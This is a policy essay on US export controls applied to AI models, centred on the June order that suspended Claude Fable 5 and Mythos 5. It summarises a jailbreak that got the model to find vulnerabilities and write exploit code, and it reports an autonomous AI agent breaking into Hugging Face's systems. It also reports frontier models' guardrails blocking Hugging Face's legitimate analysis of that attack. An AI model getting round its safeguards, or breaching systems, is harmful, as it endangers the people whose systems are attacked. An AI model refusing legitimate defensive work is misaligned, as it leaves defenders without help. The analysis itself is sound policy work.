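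BIS usually adds new controls through a public rule. It can also privately inform one company by letter that it now needs a licence, and the requirement applies immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The letters often come before a broader public restriction.

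The regulations exclude software that is already widely disseminated. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the exclusion reflects the constitutional value of free access to information. It is also practical, because a licence requirement achieves little if foreign buyers can download the same file from a public website.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong guardrails and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer guardrails and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

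Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's guardrails. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they worded their requests so that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, traced the government's action to a warning from Amazon.

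The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, which came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair the faults. It also said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

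In a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company would need a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg story. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

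The order did not forbid Americans to use the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers sent requests to computers under Anthropic's control and got answers back, without ever receiving the weights. A control on the weights alone would have affected few people other than Anthropic's foreign staff, so the order's wider effect depended on treating access to a running model as an export.

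The essay in the Harvard Law Review doubts that the regulations allow this. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release of technology, and that potential access to technology is not a release. It has also classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that even sending technology abroad is not an export if the sender properly encrypts it end to end. These rules suggest that a foreign person must actually obtain the technology for there to be an export, and a customer of Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its source code.

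Commerce could reply that a customer can obtain much of the technology through distillation, by collecting enough answers to train a rival model. The Harvard essay compares this with reverse-engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can laboriously work backwards from object code to source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The comparison helps Anthropic, but Anthropic has weakened it a little by repeatedly warning that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do extract its models' abilities through distillation.

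A narrower theory treats some of a model's answers as controlled technology. If an answer contains information necessary to build a controlled hacking tool, sending it to a foreign user might be an export. Just Security has argued that frontier models can probably produce such information, though the rules were designed for separate transfers between known parties and are poorly suited to a service for anonymous users. This theory could justify blocking particular answers, but Lutnick's letter named whole models.

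The legal provisions that Lutnick cited also fit the order poorly. One concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, whereas the order applied to foreigners everywhere. Another allows interim controls on emerging technology. On 18 June, four members of the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the law requires for such technology. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asks for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk. Two of the four, Obernolte and Lieu, introduced their own bills on emergency orders five weeks later.

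The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use. Legion Legaltech made a similar argument about hosted models when it sued over the order on 23 June. Anthropic's critics and defenders could both find support in the regulations, but the text better supports the case against the order. That case might still have failed in court because, as Cremean (2026) argues in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, courts tend to uphold export decisions.

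### How Anthropic got its models back

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a letter allowing certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in daily talks with Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the letter did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. The company made Fable 5 available to users worldwide the next day.

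In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government and Amazon on a better classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for danger. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extraordinarily strong.

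Anthropic made several commitments to the government when it announced the return:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, with technical staff to help them.
- It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for testing.
- It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.
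- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Some of these continued earlier work and others were new proposals, so it is hard to tell which Commerce had demanded. Several, including sharing new safeguards, would be of little use for an open-weight model.

### Why the tool fits open weights badly

Commerce once had a rule specifically for model weights. BIS issued it in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider set of controls on chips and AI. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an exception that let companies based in the United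 States and certain allied countries send weights to most places without a licence. The rule also covered some weights that foreign developers produced with advanced chips made using American technology.

BIS left published weights out of its export controls. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes BIS's explanation that the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The word "currently" suggests BIS thought it could require a licence for publication later if the balance changed.

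On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration began to withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that in August 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the United States opposed export controls on open-weight models. With the rule gone, the control list had no entry for model weights in June 2026, which helps explain why Commerce turned to a private letter.

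A letter could still stop an American developer from publishing weights, but only if it arrived before publication. If officials had decided that Ergo, which Amazon published on 1 December 2026, was dangerous, a letter on 30 November could have required Amazon to get a licence before releasing the weights to any foreign person. Amazon cannot keep every foreigner from downloading files on a public page, so this requirement would have prevented publication for Americans as well.

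By 2 December, the weights would have been on computers around the world. Amazon, or anyone else who passed on a copy, could have argued that they were now widely disseminated software and outside the regulations. Commerce could still have controlled an improved version that Amazon had not yet published, but it could not have controlled the original, either legally or in practice.

| Situation | Do export controls apply? | What could an order achieve? |
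|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers use a closed model online | Disputed | The company can cut them off within hours |
| A company gives unpublished weights to a foreign firm or employee | Probably, if Commerce has required a licence | It can prevent the transfer |
| A US developer is about to publish weights | Probably, though the developer could dispute it | It can keep the weights private everywhere |
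| The weights are already public | Mostly not | It can hold back unpublished later versions |

Export controls therefore have their firmest legal basis when a model's weights are about to be transferred. So far, Commerce has used them on a model whose customers never received the weights. A company can fully comply with an order restricting hosted access, but the legal basis for such an order is doubtful.

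The third row is less certain than the second. A developer could argue that the regulations stop applying to weights the moment it publishes them, so it never needs a licence. If a court accepted this, Commerce could control private transfers of weights but not their publication, which would be a strange result for a security law. The developer could also argue that weights are speech and that Commerce may not block their publication.

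### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, which are stages that a technology has to pass through and that few people control. Copying a public model involves no such stage, since anyone who has a copy can make another. Controls would therefore have to target something else that developers or users need and that is harder to copy.

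Export controls on an American open-weight model work best before publication, while one company still has all the copies and the Commerce Department knows where to send an export letter. But officials have to know about the danger by then, and without a review they could easily learn what the model can do on the same day as everyone else. An export letter would be far more useful after a review that included retraining the model than as a response to news reports.

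Export controls could also cover private transfers, such as when a developer puts closed weights in a foreign data centre or licenses them to a foreign company that runs models for customers. Commerce could allow these transfers on condition that the recipient protects the weights from theft. This security matters even for models that nobody intends to release openly, because a stolen copy that ends up online is as hard to recall as one the developer published.

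Commerce has worked more on computing power than on any other chokepoint. Chips are physical objects, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on.

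This rule avoids the legal problem in the Anthropic case. The licence applies to the chip, and BIS looks at what the data centre will do with it, so nobody has to decide whether remote use is itself an export. The rule could slow the training of the next Chinese open-weight model, but it can't affect weights that have already been released. It also wouldn't affect a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a few machines, because that takes far too little computing power to fall under the rule.

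People also disagree about how well chip controls work. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of increasingly strict controls. They suspect that the controls encouraged China to build cheaper, self-sufficient technology and give it away. But the narrowing doesn't show that the controls failed, since the gap might have narrowed faster without them. An article in Just Security argues that controls on chip-making equipment still impose real costs and delays, but cannot determine who leads in AI when open releases spread new methods around the world.

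Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have historically fared much worse than controls on physical goods. Other countries may not help much either. According to *Regulating Transfers of AI Algorithms, Training Data and Models*, from the Swedish arms control research institute SIPRI, how far, if at all, the shared international standards for export controls cover AI models is open to interpretation.

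### What the June order gained and cost

The order's clearest advantage was speed. Both models were offline within hours of the letter, three days after Anthropic released them. Even a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would normally take longer, because a warning comes first. If a developer planned to publish dangerous weights the next morning, an "is informed" letter might be the only existing federal tool fast enough to prevent it.

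Commerce acted this quickly partly because it skipped the steps that might have caught a mistake. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, complains that there was no published threshold, no technical finding and no independent review. Krikorian adds that Anthropic's account and Sacks's cannot both be true and that the public has no way to tell which is right.

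The order was also imprecise, because it restricted users by nationality when officials were worried about a jailbreak that anyone could use. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a foreign security researcher in London could not. Rozenshtein warns that a ban on foreign staff might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. Up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, though those who have since become citizens or permanent residents would not count as foreign persons. The same difficulty may arise with biological weapons. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue that export rules meant to stop the spread of these weapons may be making them more likely.

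Anthropic built a better classifier during the 18 days, which might have taken longer without the pressure. But the capability in Amazon's report was apparently common already. When Anthropic tested other models, all of them could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others can easily check a claim about named public models, and the government has published no evidence against it. If the result is right, this jailbreak added almost no risk.

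The best defence of the order does not depend on that jailbreak. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent by Blocking* argues that a government trying to prevent irreversible harm may reasonably act before it has proof, because proof could come too late. The officials had learned of one way around the guardrails of a very capable hacking model, and they could not rule out a worse one. Even Krikorian grants that an export control can gain some time.

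The argument for acting on incomplete evidence is considerably stronger for open weights than it was for Fable 5. Anthropic could have switched Fable 5 off later if someone had found a worse jailbreak, although it could not have undone earlier attacks. The argument is strongest in the last days before an open release, because the release is permanent and a mistaken order would only delay it.

Commerce had no public rule connecting test results to restrictions. Anthropic has proposed part of one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily people can find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same. The scores would help officials decide when to act against a hosted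 model, but they are of little use for open-weight models, whose users don't need a jailbreak.

The harm to defenders was real but probably modest, though a six-month ban would have been much more serious. More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless, arguing that it took tools from defenders while attackers could find similar ones elsewhere. Krikorian mentions that Mozilla's Firefox team fixed, in a single release, 271 bugs that the earlier Mythos Preview had found. But other figures in the same article suggest that a short interruption did limited damage. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects, which had patched only 97 of them, or about 6%. Most defenders had a long list of known flaws to repair before they needed a model to find more, though a strong model could also have helped them write the repairs.

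The harm to American suppliers is harder to measure. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order showed foreign governments and businesses that they could lose access to American AI overnight. Competitors saw an opportunity, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Such advertising suggests that sellers think customers are worried, but it doesn't show how many have left American suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models had grown from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before the order, so lower prices and better models are likelier explanations.

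Even so, the shutdown gave customers one more reason to choose open weights. If Commerce often uses export controls against closed models, it may push more of the world's AI use towards models that those controls cannot reach.

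## Responding once the weights are public

When officials find that a published open-weight model is dangerous, they can still make it less useful to attackers and help the likely victims prepare. Export controls can no longer contain the model, and an order to the developer will not bring back the copies. Executive Order 14409 has no procedure for this situation, but existing powers allow a response in six steps.

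| Step | Who acts | Existing authority | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the finding | CAISI, the NSA | Anyone may test a public file | Expert staff and computing | Thorough tests take weeks |
| 2. Warn defenders | CISA | Directives to civilian federal agencies, advice to everyone else | Urgent repairs interrupt services | Many operators cannot repair their systems in time |
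| 3. Remove the weights from hosts | Hosts such as Hugging Face | The hosts' own rules; some federal power over foreign technology | Honest users lose the model | Copies remain elsewhere |
| 4. Limit large-scale running | Cloud companies | Their contracts with customers | Checks on every customer | Attackers can use their own machines |
| 5. Reduce the possible harm | Software makers, DNA suppliers, health agencies | Mostly voluntary programmes and public spending | Permanent funding | Biological defences take months or years |
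| 6. Investigate misuse | The Justice Department | Existing criminal law | Investigators' time | The harm has usually happened, and many attackers live abroad |

The steps can overlap and require different amounts of evidence. A mistaken warning wastes some of defenders' time, so CISA can reasonably send one after preliminary tests. Removing a model from every large host takes it away from all its honest users, so officials should first be confident that the danger is real and new.

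### Confirming the finding and warning defenders

CAISI or the NSA can download a public model and start testing it on the day they hear of a danger. A full assessment takes weeks, but a test of one suspected ability could be much quicker. The testers would have to remove the model's refusal training and run the same test on older open models. If an older model does equally well, taking the new one down will achieve little, although defenders still need to know about the danger.

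A quick response depends on staff who are already in place. NTIA's comparison of policy options, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, says continuous monitoring needs technical, social, legal and economic expertise, and secure storage for research. NTIA warns that a badly run programme could use up public money without reducing the risk much. CFG recommends permanent response teams in national security agencies, which would record incidents such as attacks with AI-written code and share what they learn with other countries.

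CISA can then issue a Binding Operational Directive, which requires civilian federal agencies to take a security measure. After the June order, it issued one requiring agencies to rank software updates by risk. These directives generally don't apply to private companies, so a hospital or water company can choose whether to follow CISA's advice.

Attackers can now use AI to write an exploit within minutes of learning about a flaw, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The article also cites a March report from the security company Mandiant that found patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits. Operators of some custom-built industrial systems cannot install patches and have to reduce the risk in other ways.

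CISA is also less able to spread a warning than it was. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Trump administration severely weakened the agency and froze many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that the new task force did not include CISA, and that experts thought this could hamper its work with those operators.

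### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to keep participants from duplicating each other's searches, find and confirm flaws, decide which repairs are most urgent, and help distribute them.

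The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle in mid-July and said open-source software groups and infrastructure companies had helped build it. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the administration did not name these partners, though it expected Anthropic to be one. It also did not specify which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day.

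A report passes through Gold Eagle in roughly four stages:

1. A company or researcher submits a flaw through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs.
2. Software removes duplicate reports, checks the rest and ranks them.
3. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center decide which flaws need a coordinated response and work with the software's makers.
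4. The clearinghouse passes confirmed flaws and repairs to software makers, federal agencies and infrastructure operators.

Gold Eagle cannot order repairs. It also handles software flaws, not warnings about AI models, so it would help with a dangerous open model only if testers reported the specific flaws the model had found.

Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that finding flaws was never the bottleneck. Most of the flaws Anthropic reported remain unpatched, which supports her argument. The backlog also reduces the value of closed models' five-month lead over open ones, because an open model that catches up can find the same flaws, and attackers can exploit any that are still unpatched.

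Moussouris adds that a central body cannot set one order in which to make repairs that suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. Gold Eagle also cannot coordinate researchers who don't take part. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center had too few funded analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. A database of serious unrepaired flaws would also be an obvious target for foreign spies and criminals.

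Companies also have legal reasons not to report flaws. A cybersecurity lawyer warned in July that reporting a flaw could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share some kinds of threat information. But the law firm Wiley Rein noted in an alert, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), that the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and advised companies to check whether it covered what they sent to Gold Eagle. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies might be especially reluctant to report flaws that had no fix yet (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*).

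There is little public evidence of what Gold Eagle has achieved. The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. A month later, experts still disagreed about whether it was needed. Alex Stamos, of the security company Corridor, thought that private companies were doing the job well and that the government should restaff CISA instead. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, thought the government had an important role in telling people what to do about a flaw. Lorenc's view seems right for a rural hospital, which can't follow every new report. Moussouris recommended measuring how long repairs took before and after the launch. Without that comparison, nobody will be able to tell whether Gold Eagle made repairs faster.

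### What removal from hosts achieves

Hosts can delete a model under their own rules, and officials can ask them to. Ordering them to delete it would be harder to justify. The Commerce Department can prohibit dealings in information technology from companies linked to a foreign adversary, and in 2024 it used this power to ban American sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It might try to use the same power against an American host that distributes Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this would not cover Amazon's Ergo. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would mostly bind the developer.

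After one large takedown, thousands of the banned models turned up on another site. In May 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai announced that it would ban image models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people, after pressure from payment processors. It gave uploaders "a short period of time" before removal. Users organised an effort to copy the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that a public search tool listed them, which made them easy to find there.

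The ban may still have reduced access. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai and found 33,804 that reproduced real people. If the copied models came from that group, about 15% of it reappeared on Hugging Face, and the ban could have removed up to 85% from easy public reach. The reduction would be far smaller if other copies moved to sites that nobody counted. Either way, the advance notice was a mistake that governments should not repeat. When hosts remove a dangerous model, they should do so on the same day and without warning.

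They would also have to keep looking for copies. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports that Civitai blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for producing child sexual abuse images, and removed between five and ten models a month. Hugging Face's enforcement appeared more reactive. Archive sites make this harder. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models adapted for harmful services, found that the archive site CivArchive gave direct download links for 5,764 of these models, or 69% of those it listed.

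Copies of language models spread in a similar way. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that other people repackaged each original uncensored model an average of 2.4 times, usually in compressed forms that are easier to run. One publisher's 192 originals led to about 1,800 compressed copies, more than nine for each. The study also found that app developers mostly adopt a model after someone has compressed it. Removing a model in the first hours could therefore achieve much more than removing it a month later, when compressed copies are already in other people's accounts.

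Removal would probably be more effective for a very large model than the Civitai case suggests. Most of the files in that case were small add-ons that anyone could keep on a laptop. A language model with one trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, or about 500 gigabytes when compressed to four bits, and few casual users would store a file that large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that removal is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but that motivated people can still obtain copies.

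Removing a model can also hurt defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company first tried to use frontier models to analyse the attack, but their guardrails blocked the work, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that this kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, inside the company. If hosts had deleted GLM-5.2 as too dangerous, a company that hadn't already downloaded it would not have had this option during an attack.

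Private hosts can remove models inconsistently. Hugging Face once took down two models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*. If officials ask for a removal in private, the public may not learn whether the reason was security or politics. If officials published the request and their reason, that would be easier to judge, but it would also draw attention to the model.

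### Limits on commercial computing

A stored copy does no harm until a computer runs it, and the largest models need expensive machines that many users rent. Cloud companies can easily stop offering a dangerous model as a ready-made service. They would find it much harder to stop a customer who rents an empty machine and loads the weights privately, because they would have to inspect the customer's files. A list of known hashes would not help much, since changing a single weight changes the file's hash.

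Federal rules on cloud computing have focused on foreign customers and training. In January 2024, for example, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who train large models. A reporting threshold designed for training would miss almost all misuse of models whose weights are already public.

A limit on spending would not work well either. In AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, each successful attack cost about $42. At that price, a thousand attacks would cost $42,000, which a criminal could divide among several accounts without attracting attention. Cloud companies would do better to look for signs of attacks, such as a rented machine that probes thousands of outside networks. They can do this without reading private files, and they can cut off the customer whatever model is running. This would make large criminal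 campaigns more expensive but would not stop someone with a few suitable machines at home.

### Why biological defences take longer

Software makers can sometimes repair a flaw in days, but nobody can make a population immune to a new virus that quickly. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine eleven months later. That was exceptionally fast, and most people still waited months for a dose. If open models caught up on a dangerous biological ability in about five months, as they did on hacking, even a vaccine programme that fast would not have finished in time.

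Stockpiles save time only if the government has foreseen the threat. The United States keeps a large supply of smallpox vaccine, but it cannot store a vaccine against a virus that does not exist yet. Vaccines and drugs also expire, so the government has to keep paying to replace them. Masks and other protective equipment work against many diseases, so they are a better purchase when nobody knows what an attacker might choose.

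Companies that make synthetic DNA can help stop an attack earlier by comparing each order with the genes of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. A model can give an amateur instructions, but the amateur still needs materials, so this screening gives some protection against every model, open or closed. Coverage is uneven, however. Many large suppliers screen voluntarily, and the US government has relied mainly on guidance and on conditions attached to research funding. Covering the remaining suppliers requires new rules, inspections and agreements with other countries.

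Screening does allow one quick response. If testers find that a model gives real help with a particular pathogen, they can tell DNA suppliers in confidence, and the suppliers can screen related orders more carefully. CFG also recommends stronger protection for sensitive biological databases and closer oversight of laboratory equipment and materials. These measures take time to set up, so most of a biological response has to be in place before anyone publishes the weights.

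### Investigating misuse

Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It creates no new crime and relies on existing laws, including those against identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud. These laws apply whether the criminal uses an open or a closed model.

The developer of a closed model may have records of what a suspect asked and when. Nobody keeps such records for a private copy of an open-weight model unless the suspect does, so investigators have to work from payments, traces on the victim's network and the records of any rented machines. Prosecution may deter ordinary criminals within reach of American police, but it is much less likely to deter a foreign intelligence service, or someone who wants to cause a pandemic and doesn't expect to survive it.

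### Staged release as a way to buy time

Some of these defences take so long that a developer can help most by delaying publication while others prepare. In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps and checks for problems before each one. For an open-weight model, the steps might be:

1. Selected defenders use the model on the developer's servers.
2. The public uses it as an online service, with monitoring and filters.
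3. Approved researchers study it more closely, either in a protected environment or with a copy of the weights.
4. The developer publishes the weights.

The developer can stop at any point before the fourth step, though giving copies to researchers adds a risk of leaks. CFG compares this kind of access with UK Biobank, a medical database open only to approved researchers, who must follow security rules. CFG's system would not guarantee that every model reaches the fourth step, and CFG accepts that some models may become too capable for any safe form of open release. Maintaining the system would take money and staff that a small developer might not have.

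The steps need conditions as well as dates. One proposal that NTIA cites would have developers keep the weights private until a secured release had run long enough without substantial harm. This is a useful minimum but weak evidence of safety, because the people most likely to misuse the weights would avoid a service that monitors them. A better condition would require both a test of the retrained model and progress by defenders, such as software makers having repaired most of the serious flaws the model found.

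The length of the delay should depend on the danger. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was twice as long as the average gap between an exploit and its patch in Mandiant's figures. Two weeks could help with a few urgent software flaws but would hardly help with a biological danger. For that, a developer would need to wait many months, and the wait would be useful only if the government used the time for screening and medical supplies.

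In the United States, developers decide whether an open release happens in stages. NTIA listed mandatory staged release as an option in 2024, but Executive Order 14409 does not provide for it.

### Whether responsibility should follow control

Dries Buytaert, in *Responsibility follows control* (2026), objects to treating the release of a model as the only decision that matters. Buytaert founded Drupal, a widely used open-source system for building websites, and supports open weights. The argument is that harm usually depends on several people's choices, and that each should answer for the choices they control:

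- Developers control training, testing and the decision to release.
- Hosts control the information they show about a model's origin and the security checks on its files.
- Companies that build products control which data and tools the model can use, and when a person has to approve its actions.
- Users control deliberate misuse.

Suppose a company connects an open model to its customer database and lets it delete records without approval. If the model deletes the wrong records, the company could have prevented the loss by limiting the model's permissions, while the developer might never have heard of the company. A rule on permissions would prevent more accidents of this kind than a rule on publishing weights, and it would also apply to closed models, which can make the same mistake.

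Buytaert once wanted something like an FDA for software but now prefers rules like those for cars. Manufacturers have to meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The comparison helps with ordinary products, but someone who publishes weights cannot see who downloads them from another site, whereas a bar can see its customers and refuse to serve them.

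The comparison with Drupal has a similar limit. When Drupal's security team publishes a fix, website owners install it because they want their sites to be safe. An open-weight developer can also publish a safer version of a model, but a criminal has no reason to switch to it.

A person who runs a private copy to plan an attack controls the model, its tools and its permissions. Under Buytaert's principle, nearly all the responsibility falls on the attacker. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but it won't stop an attacker who doesn't fear punishment. DNA suppliers and other defenders might still stop the attack. If they can't, the last chance to prevent it was when the developer decided whether to publish the model.

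Buytaert accepts this and would let a government block a release in rare cases, if there is clear evidence for two conditions. The release must make mass-casualty or comparably widespread harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and blocking it must meaningfully reduce the danger. People disagree about whether a ban in one country can meet the second condition. In July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first, but thought one eventually would.

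The demand for clear evidence is reasonable for most harms, because prosecutions and product rules can at least partly correct a mistaken release. It is harder to defend for a model that might help someone start a pandemic. Officials can lift a mistaken block later, so weaker evidence could justify a short delay, with Buytaert's stricter test for anything longer.

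## Free-speech limits on stopping publication

An order that forbids a developer to publish a model's weights may be a prior restraint, which is a government ban on expression before publication. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars laws that abridge the freedom of speech, and American courts distrust prior restraints more than almost any other limit on speech. They generally expect the government to allow publication and punish it afterwards if it broke a valid law. For open weights, however, only a ban before publication is fully effective.

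An order to switch off a hosted service may avoid this problem. When the Commerce Department stopped Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it interrupted a service, and Anthropic was not trying to publish the weights. A challenge would still be possible. Bartholdi (2026) argues in *AI + 1A*, a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, that the First Amendment protects a model's answers because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. On that view, a shutdown restricts what users can read. But the government could defend the shutdown as a rule about a dangerous service, without asking a court to approve a ban on publishing a particular file.

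### Whether weights are speech

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. The best-known lower-court cases concern encryption programs, which the United States once controlled like weapons. Anyone who wanted to post one online needed an export licence, because foreigners could download it.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission to publish either. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas, much as economists use graphs. The court then agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew its opinion. According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute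 Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), the government settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein post the program. Other courts often cite the withdrawn opinion, but it has no legal force.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, as musicians use a score. A professor who wanted to post encryption code to show students how computers work had challenged the export rules that restricted it. The court did not decide whether those rules were valid, and sent the case back to a lower court to apply the right test. The decision is still good law in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

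Weights look more like machine-readable object code than like source code, and Mark and Scher (2025) rely on this comparison in *Governing AI R&D* when they predict that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. The comparison helps the government less than they suggest. In Bernstein's case, the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on whether the First Amendment protects object code, although Mark and Scher say that it declined to protect it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit assumed that the First Amendment covers even object code when one programmer shares it with another.

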